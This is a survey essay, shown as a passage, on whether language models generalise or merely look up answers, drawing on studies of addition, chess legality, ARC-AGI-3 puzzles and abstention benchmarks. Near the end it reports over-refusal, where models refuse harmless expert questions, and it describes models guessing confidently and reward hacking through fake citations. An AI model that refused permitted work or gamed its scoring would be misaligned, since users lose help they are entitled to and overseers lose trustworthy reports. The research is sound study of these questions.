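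In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something closer to the rotating circles in three other models. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. The models represent each number by its position on a straight line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which together make a shape like a helix. On the circle of 10, 36 lies at 6 tenths of a turn and 59 at 9 tenths. These add up to one full turn and 5 tenths, which gives 5, the last digit of the sum.

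"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with a different first number and inserting the original number's helix position. This restored 7.21 points of the model's preference for the original answer, compared with 8.34 when the model's full internal state was inserted. A fit without circles restored only 3.09 points. The experiments failed to isolate the step that combines the two helices into a third.

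*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by memorising answers or following a single algorithm. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the score of the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to different patterns, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and the researchers could assign 91% of the most important ones to a recognisable type.

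The accounts overlap, since a neuron that favours answers ending in 5 could be part of a stored digit sum, a circle or a bag of heuristics. The last two studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the method they describe may be one of several working together. Newer work supports a shared mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B converts months, weekdays and hours into ordinary numbers and adds them all with the same base-10 circles.

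### Longer numbers

None of these three studies tested long numbers, but the mechanisms they describe all suggest that accuracy should fall as numbers get longer, unless the model has some further procedure. Stored digit sums would be enough for any length if the model repeated the step for every column and passed on the carries. The path traced for 36 + 59 instead relies on an estimate accurate to within about five, which is much harder to make for a sum in the billions. On the circles, 95 and 195 have the same position, so only the straight line separates them, and preliminary tests suggest that GPT-J's line is too noisy for precise addition. Neurons that respond to ranges of numbers can help only with the ranges they cover.

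*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 and found that all of them added long numbers poorly. In most errors, the model either shifted one number sideways before adding or got a carry wrong where the digits in a column added up to 9 or 10. These two mistakes accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The carry errors looked largely like independent slips. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, that is 90% for five close carries and 49% for 35. This suggests a procedure with occasional mistakes rather than a lookup table with missing entries. The same calculation can be applied to the scores Barman and colleagues reported for five-digit and 35-digit sums. If the chance of a slip is the same for every digit, Qwen3-32B's 90% should have fallen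 to 0.9⁷, or 48%. It fell to 39%, which is fairly close. Llama-3.1-70B's 82% should have fallen to 25% but fell to zero, so slips at a constant rate cannot explain its failure.

Barman and colleagues also examined models trained on addition up to a certain number of digits. The models were almost perfect up to that length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. The researchers tried six remedies from earlier work. Many let the models add longer numbers, but none eliminated the collapse.

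A network can hold a procedure for adding long numbers. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, although it also saw their accuracy scores at greater lengths. In all ten sessions, the finished model got every sum right in a sealed test of 3,000 problems with numbers of up to 30 digits. When the researchers instead trained a small set of additional weights on the same practice material, accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. They note that better training methods for long numbers exist.

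## Chess positions that no recorded game contains

The rules of chess are as exact as those of addition, and a short program can check whether a move is legal. But nobody knows a short rule for finding the best move. Unfamiliar positions can therefore test separately whether a system follows the rules and whether it plays well.

Chess programs have long used real lookup tables. An opening book stores positions from the first moves of a game, each with one or more recommended replies. An endgame tablebase stores every position with only a few pieces left, and its result under perfect play. A program builds a tablebase by starting from all the checkmates and working backwards one move at a time until it has dealt with every position. Three particular pieces can stand on the board in at most 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, and each further piece multiplies that number by about 60. Modern tablebases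 cover every position with up to seven pieces.

A tablebase entry is provably right, while a book entry is only a move that experts recommend. Neither table returns anything for a position it doesn't contain, and most of a typical game is in neither. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, simulated 50 games by picking each move from an engine's top three. They counted a position as covered if it appeared in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players or had at most seven pieces. Coverage started high and dropped quickly. It was lowest around move 30, with about 20 pieces on the board, and rose again from about move 49 as some games got down to seven pieces.

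Even a huge collection of games contains only a tiny share of the possible chess positions. If each of the 2.7 million games had 80 positions that occurred in no other game, the database would hold 216 million positions. Claude Shannon estimated that about 10⁴³ are possible.

When the tables have no entry, the program falls back on search. It tries each legal move, each reply to that move and so on, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best reply. It can skip replies that wouldn't change its choice. If one move guarantees an even game, and the program finds a reply to another move that wins the opponent a knight for nothing, it doesn't need to examine the remaining replies to that second move. The engine Stockfish uses this method, and in *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) it found the right move in every puzzle position,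 even with only 0.05 seconds to search. An engine with an opening book therefore combines a lookup table with a program that calculates. Someone who sees only the moves can't tell which part produced a given move, except perhaps by how fast it came.

### Illegal moves

A language model has no separate opening book and no built-in search. Pleiss and colleagues tested several models on three sets of 500 positions:

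- Well-known positions each occur at least 1,000 times in the database.
- Random-move positions come from ten random legal moves by each side, and none of them is in the database.
- Scattered positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Many of them could never arise in a game.

The models received each position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row. Without using tools, they had to return one move, written in two notations, and a reason of at most three sentences. Every position had at least one legal move, so an explicit error was never the right response. The table below gives the share of answers that did not contain a legal move.

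| Model and setting | Well-known | Random-move | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The GPT-5 rows use notation that gives a move's start and end squares, and the other rows use standard notation, such as Nf3 for a knight moving to f3. The notation affects the results somewhat. In standard notation, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave no legal move in at least 70% of the scattered positions.

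A table that returns the nearest row would make similar mistakes. It would return the move stored for the most similar position even if another piece now blocked that move.

GPT-5 found a legal move in scattered positions far more often with moderate reasoning than with minimal reasoning. A lookup table doesn't easily explain this, because extra time doesn't add rows to it. With moderate reasoning, the model wrote about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each scattered position, five times as many as for a well-known one. Pleiss and colleagues calculated that 1,000 tokens of reasoning improved play by 22.5% on well-known positions but by only 3.8% on scattered ones, and concluded that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. But a low gain per token is weak evidence of memorisation, because when a problem takes more steps, each step contributes a smaller share of the solution, whatever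 the method.

### Why legality is better evidence than move quality

The researchers also measured how well the models played, using Stockfish to estimate how much each move worsened the player's position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 9 centipawns per legal move in well-known positions and 186, nearly two pawns, in scattered ones.

This could mean that the model depends on familiar patterns, or that the scattered positions are harder. When pieces are scattered across the board, one mistake can lose a queen. Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine based on a neural network, had two seconds for each position, and its average loss also ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the sets.

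The rules of chess are the same on every board, so somebody who knows them should still be able to check a move correctly in a strange position, though it may take longer. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in which experts and novices had to detect checks on simplified boards. When letters replaced the usual symbols for the pieces, the players took longer but still made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Nobody gave people the scattered positions themselves, so we can't compare them directly with the models.

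In one scattered position, White's best reply to a check was to move the king, after which Black could not stop a white pawn from becoming a queen. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning proposed a knight capture that ignored the check. With moderate reasoning, it proposed a different knight capture, which was legal but lost 992 centipawns, so a test of legality alone would miss the error. A program that picked legal moves at random also chose this second capture.

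Checks also complicate the evidence from illegal moves. The side to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions but in only two of the 500 well-known ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. A model that had never learned this rule could still make a legal move in 99.6% of the well-known positions. Some of the rise in illegal moves may therefore come from a rule that the well-known positions hardly tested, rather than from one that the model can apply only on familiar boards.

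About 59 of the 61 failures by GPT-5 with moderate reasoning involved a check. It failed to give a legal move in 21.9% of the scattered positions with a check and 0.9% of those without one. Other models also had trouble in positions without a check. When all positions with a check are excluded, GPT-4o's failure rate still rose from 32.7% on random-move positions to 51.7% on scattered ones.

Claude Opus 4.6's illegal-move rate of 72.0% partly reflects the answer format. In 200 of the 500 scattered positions, the model ignored its instructions, began reasoning in ordinary text, and reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. Almost none of these answers contained a legal move, so the researchers counted them as illegal. Among the other 300, the rate was 54.3%, still far above the 2.2% for well-known positions, though the model may have stayed within the limit mostly on easier boards.

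### A network that kept to the rules

A neural network trained only on chess followed the rules much better. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million weights on about 526 million boards, each labelled with the move Stockfish rated best. They first removed about 2.5 million boards in which one side had more pieces of a type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such boards can arise when a pawn reaches the far end and becomes another piece. The network could output any move, legal or not.

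| Test boards | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Boards like those in training | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game. The boards in the last row contain the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights, with White to move.

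Several moves are often equally good at the start of a game, so a network can play well without matching Stockfish's first choice. On the Chess960 boards, 88.8% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's top ten, though there are at most about 20 legal moves. In the puzzles, usually only one move is good, so the 67.7% there is better evidence of how well the network plays.

On the knight boards, the network mostly followed the rules but played hardly better than a random choice of legal moves. A board with nine knights and three rooks has very roughly 80 legal moves. Two squares named at random would make a legal move about 2% of the time. The network's moves were legal 90.2% of the time, which requires something close to the rules. But a random choice among 80 legal moves would match one of Stockfish's top ten about 12% of the time, and the network did so 13.8% of the time.

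The network could also play whole games under changed rules. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network made legal moves 96% of the time, and playing Black it won 76 of 250 games against weakened versions of an engine built for such variants. It still finished last in that tournament, compared with third of six in ordinary chess, against weakened versions of Stockfish, and fifth in Chess960.

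The network did relatively better in Chess960 against users of a public chess site than against Stockfish. Its rating on the site was about the same as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people rely on memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces handicaps them as well as the network, whereas Stockfish searches for a move in the same way in both games.

### Why the two studies differ

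Training explains part of the difference. The chess network learned only chess, from hundreds of millions of positions in one format, whereas a general language model learns chess along with everything else in its data.

The tests also differ. Most of the unfamiliar boards that Mészáros and colleagues used came from real games and differed from the training data by a piece or two. The knight boards are as odd as the scattered positions, but Black has only a king and can't give check, so the rule that GPT-5 broke in most of its illegal moves never applies to White. That rule doesn't apply at the start of a Chess960 game either.

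The puzzles provide some evidence on a related rule, that a player may not move a piece if doing so would expose their own king to attack. This rule restricted at least one piece in 342 of the puzzles, and the network broke it in four of them. It made no other illegal moves in the puzzles. So it had learned more than how each piece moves, at least for boards that resemble real games.

Pleiss and colleagues propose testing specialised chess networks on positions as unfamiliar as those they gave the language models. If such a network made legal moves when the pieces were scattered and a king was in check, the language models' failures would seem to result from how they learned chess. If it failed too, the positions would be a better explanation.

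### The lookup-table theory

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished draft by Cunningham from April 2026, makes the broader claim that a large language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Models have seen far more data than any person but generalise less well, so they should be bad at rare tasks. Cunningham's example is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. A person who plays chess should be only a little worse at chmess than at chess, but a typical language model should be much worse.

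The theory's "if and only if" claim is hard to test because it doesn't define "sufficiently similar". If a model solves an unusual problem, a defender can always look for something similar in the data afterwards. The theory's comparison with people is easier to test. It predicts that a task's rarity affects a model's success more than a person's, even for tasks of the same difficulty. The illegal moves on scattered boards fit this prediction, but confirming it would require results from people on the same boards.

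Under the theory, a model can also succeed at a rare task by splitting it into common ones. Few texts ask for 132 × 832 and the capital of Bolivia together, but each question alone is ordinary. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes its name less accurate, because a language model that can divide new tasks into familiar parts and combine the results works more like the IBM 1620 with its stored digit sums than like a list of whole questions and answers.

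In a looser version of the idea, the table holds short calculations instead of answers. A language model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence per token. It may therefore hold a vast number of short procedures and combine those that fit the input. Lindsey and colleagues traced paths of this kind in a model adding 36 and 59. On this view, a model could be very capable without the world model, planner and preferences that Altair expects an agent to have.

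The main objection is that the limit applies only to a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning can use the result of each step in the next, drawing on both the words it wrote and its internal activity from earlier tokens. People also have a small short-term memory and rely on rules of thumb, yet they can solve long problems. On scattered boards, GPT-5 usually broke the rules when it had little room to reason and usually kept them when it had more, which fits both the idea and the objection. Short procedures can add up to a long calculation, so finding them inside a model does not establish a limit on which new inputs it can handle.

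### Games without instructions

Language models have read many descriptions of the rules of chess, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives players no rules. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a set of possible actions. The player has to try actions to find out what they do and what counts as winning.

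*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency as well as success, counting every action a player takes on first meeting a game, including those spent exploring. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring compares the model with the second best of ten people playing for the first time. The score for a level is that person's number of actions divided by the model's, squared. If the person needed 10 actions and the model 100, the model gets 1%. A very low score can therefore come from slow success as well as from failure.

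People solved all 135 games without instructions, while every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. Scores have since risen quickly.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the July figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

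The model scored 62.7% in a setup where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the same model scored 99.9% when the setup preserved its reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with reasoning preserved in the same way.

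Some of the early failures were due to the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. Its weights stayed the same, so its earlier failure on the later levels did not show that it couldn't work out the rules.

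These results also count against the suggestion by Pleiss and colleagues that the refinements behind recent progress might not be enough for robust generalisation. In their chess study, average loss on scattered positions fell by 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The newest model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026 and scored 0.25% on ARC-AGI-3 the following month. The study's illegal-move rates are therefore a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 would do, though success at puzzle games is only indirect evidence about chess.

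GPT-6 Astra's method is more informative than its score. According to ARC Prize, it expressed the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. Zeng and colleagues had other models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and plan with it, which raised the models' scores on the public games to between 95% and 99%. In both cases, the system built a small program for the game while playing it, which a table of stored moves can't do.

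Defenders of the lookup-table theory can point out that developers could train later models for the test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and The Decoder considers training on similar puzzles a plausible reason for the model's gain on that test. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It wrote out the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) similarly suggests that gains on earlier ARC tests may come mostly from huge amounts of artificial training data.

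Hand-written help can fail to transfer. With a program tailored to one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But practicing on similar games differs from storing the moves for each game, as a lookup table would. Someone who has played many puzzle games will probably learn a new one faster, even without having memorized its moves.

### A proof that nobody had written

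An open mathematical conjecture avoids most of this uncertainty about what was in the training data. Mathematicians posed the cycle double cover conjecture in the 1970s, and nobody had proved it before July 2026. It concerns networks of points joined by lines in which removing any single line leaves all connected points still connected. According to the conjecture, every such network has a collection of loops in which each line belongs to exactly two loops. For the edges of a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, because each edge borders two faces. The difficult cases are networks that have no such obvious faces.

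OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the problem. No lookup table could have held the proof, since there was no existing proof to copy. This rules out the strictest version of the lookup-table theory, in which a model can only return answers somebody has already written down. The model could still have used known theorems and methods of proof, as a mathematician does.

But one proof is little evidence of how often a model succeeds on new problems. The model that proved the conjecture scored only 7.8%, at least in the official setup, on puzzle games that untrained people could solve. A person with the same mathematical ability would surely have done better. These uneven results fit the comparative part of Cunningham's theory, which is that unfamiliarity can hurt language models more than it hurts people, and by more than the task's difficulty would suggest.

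This weaker claim is about how fast accuracy falls as inputs become less familiar, and it could hold even if the model is not a lookup table. The rate depends on the model, how long it has to reason and what it can remember between steps. Testing the claim properly would require choosing a measure of familiarity beforehand and having people attempt the same tasks. The scattered chess positions would be a good start, with equal numbers of checks in the familiar and unfamiliar sets.

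## Language models asked questions that have no answer

Every position in the chess tests had a legal move, so a model could never do well by declining to give one. But for many questions that people ask language models, the best reply may be to admit ignorance, ask for a missing detail or correct the question.

Sometimes the model does not know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The question is still a valid input, and a friend of Kalai's could answer it.

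Other questions leave out information needed to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give the dog. The question can't be answered until the owner supplies the dog's weight.

A question can also rest on a false premise. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of a test consisting of nonsense questions, quotes an answer about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. The phrase is not a standard legal term, and a good reply points that out.

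A table that reports missing rows would return the same error for all three questions, as it did for "1000 + 1" and "12 + cat". A language model can give a different reply to each, but it can confuse the reasons why a question has no answer. Asked about a product that came out after its training, it may reply that the product does not exist. *DeclineCraft* (2026) does not count such denials as correct abstentions, because the model's sources cannot show whether the product exists at the time of the question.

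### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number from 0 up to 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence, p, is greater than t, so the model should answer only then. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80%, its expected score is 0.2 points, so it should answer.

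The rule is much older than language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues cite a 1970 article by C. K. Chow as a classic source in the final version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Chow studied machines that recognise patterns, such as printed letters, and may reject a pattern instead of naming it, which is known as the reject option. The best policy is to reject a pattern whenever the probability of its most likely label falls below a fixed threshold. A higher threshold means fewer errors but more rejections. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, so it should be much higher for a question about a dog's medicine than for a crossword clue.

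### Exam grading

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model makes with confidence. Kalai and colleagues explain why hallucinations occur and why they persist.

The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn, but a stranger's birthday doesn't. The researchers proved a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

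Later training could teach the model to decline in these cases, but most tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which amounts to setting t to 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so they tend to favour models that guess.

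Kalai and colleagues illustrated the effect with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

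The last two rows also show that GPT-5-mini answered another 61.7% of the questions when told to guess, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of these guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it was free to decline. Its decisions to decline were therefore a useful guide to which questions it was likely to get wrong.

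Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the questions of the main benchmarks, rather than adding more special tests for hallucination. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

### Objections to the grading account

A model may answer wrongly because training rewarded guessing, or because it cannot detect that it lacks the fact. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. The paper compares questions about obscure real sources with questions that have no answer, so that the model's ability to retrieve the fact is nearly the same in both cases but the honest reply differs.

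One of Kalai and colleagues' results makes this objection more pressing. They told four leading models how much credit they would get for declining to answer, at levels equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error. All four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Training may have left the models prone to guessing, or they may have overestimated their chances of being right. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

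*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes confident answers partly to training on human feedback, which can reward them whether or not they are correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but a model with limited memory can't always separate the facts it has stored from false claims, even under heavy penalties for confident mistakes.

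If developers reward a model for declining, it may learn to decline everything. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, showed this with a small network learning to get through a maze. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal, nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time, and a smaller reward for going to a safe square nearby. Under a standard training method, the network almost stopped going to the safe square when the reward there was 0.1, but soon went there every time when it was 0.3 or more. By then it reached the goal too rarely for training to teach it to head there again.

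Their solution was to replace the average reward with

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error),

where c sets how much caution is worth. As success becomes rare, its logarithm falls steeply, so the pressure to attempt the task does not fade. They used this method to train a language model with 4 billion weights on mathematics. On problems from the AIME, an American school competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

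Arora and colleagues' results support Kalai and colleagues' central claim that rewards affect how much a model guesses. They also show that a better scoring rule doesn't guarantee better behaviour, because the training method has to be able to find that behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reached a compatible result with ordinary rewards, finding that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

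Kalai and colleagues note that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The dog's owner, for example, will not specify a 9-point penalty for a wrong dose. In ordinary use, even a model that declines to answer when it should if penalties are stated still has to estimate how serious an error would be.

### AbstentionBench

SimpleQA tests only whether a model knows a fact. AbstentionBench covers more reasons to decline to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and sorted them into six types: questions with no known answer, false premises, answers that may have changed since training, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. They made some questions by deleting the opening facts from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. The datasets also contain answerable questions, so a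 model can be wrong to decline.

The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They mainly measured recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did barely better than small ones. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

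Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching correct answers through long written working. Surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models their developers had started from. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects of their training. They often invented the missing facts, and sometimes expressed doubt in the working but not in the final answer. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

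Kalai and colleagues' account would predict this, because nearly every problem in such training has an answer and only a right answer earns a reward. The models also fail partly because they don't act on information they have. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet fail to abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, models abstained more often when instructed on when to decline, which would be hard to explain if they had no information about which questions were unanswerable.

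Later work suggests that the damage comes from what the training rewards, not from reasoning itself. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the improvement in its title. Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics model on AbstentionBench without training it on that kind of question. They measured F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). As they made the model more cautious, its F1 rose from 0.472 to 0.677. A standard model of the same size scored 0.590.

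### Unknown facts in 2026

The models in AbstentionBench are now old. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of difficult factual questions launched in October 2026, reports three figures for current models. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, or t = 0.5.

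Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

The published figures are enough to work out how the first and third of these models would rank under other penalties.

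| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model. But when it does not give a right answer, it gives a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. The last column assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if told about the higher penalty.

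Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. But it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly, or its net score would have put it in the top three.

### Nonsense questions

BullshitBench tests whether a model challenges a false premise. According to Arena, the second version has 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge or acceptance of the nonsense, and they agree roughly 80% of the time.

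The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until late 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense questions at least half the time. Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to push back more than 70% of the time, and Arena describes the 4.5 and 4.6 series as far ahead of all other providers' models. In petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, the chat version of GPT-5.5 from May 2026 clearly pushed back on 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Larger and newer models from other companies did not catch up automatically, so the difference probably comes from training choices.

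The grading is open to dispute. Asked about "fiduciary intensity", Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this is not a standard legal term, then offered a definition and built a scoring system on it. All three judges gave the reply zero. Ashita Orbis objects that the model had detected the false premise and failed only to refuse. The reply could be useful to a lawyer who wants to invent such a measure, but someone who thought the term already existed might miss the warning. The score therefore depends on how firmly a model objects as well as whether it notices the problem.

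### A model that always declines

The nonsense test doesn't penalise objections to sensible questions, so even a lookup table with no rows would get full marks if it replied "That question makes no sense" to everything.

In an earlier 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. With only about a billion weights, the model can store few obscure facts, so it probably declined nearly every question. Its net score would then be close to zero, which is why the net score is the better summary.

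A model can also inflate its F1 score by declining every question. If half the questions in a test are unanswerable, this gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. Arora and colleagues' model scored almost the same at its most cautious setting, so reports of F1 should also give the share of answerable questions the model declined.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives models each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the choices and once with that answer replaced by another wrong one. Both versions include an option to abstain. Models should choose it only in the second version, so the test measures both how often they abstain when a right answer is available and how often they answer when none is.

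Another experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows the trade-off between errors and needless refusals in leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. The right-hand column below is derived from the published scores.

| Model | Right answers, before and after the check | Wrong answers, before and after |
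|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

GPT-5's share of right answers was 7 points lower, and its share of wrong answers was 30 points lower. That is a better result if a wrong answer counts against a model as much as a right answer counts for it, but a worse one if wrong answers carry no penalty.

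Safety training and filters meant to block dangerous requests can also make a model refuse harmless questions, even when it has no doubt about the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% when a second model answered the questions it had refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. *RefusalBench* gave 19 models identical prompts about biological research in May 2026, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A user who sees only "I can't help with that" can't tell whether the model lacked the answer or refused for safety reasons.

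### Recognising unfamiliar input

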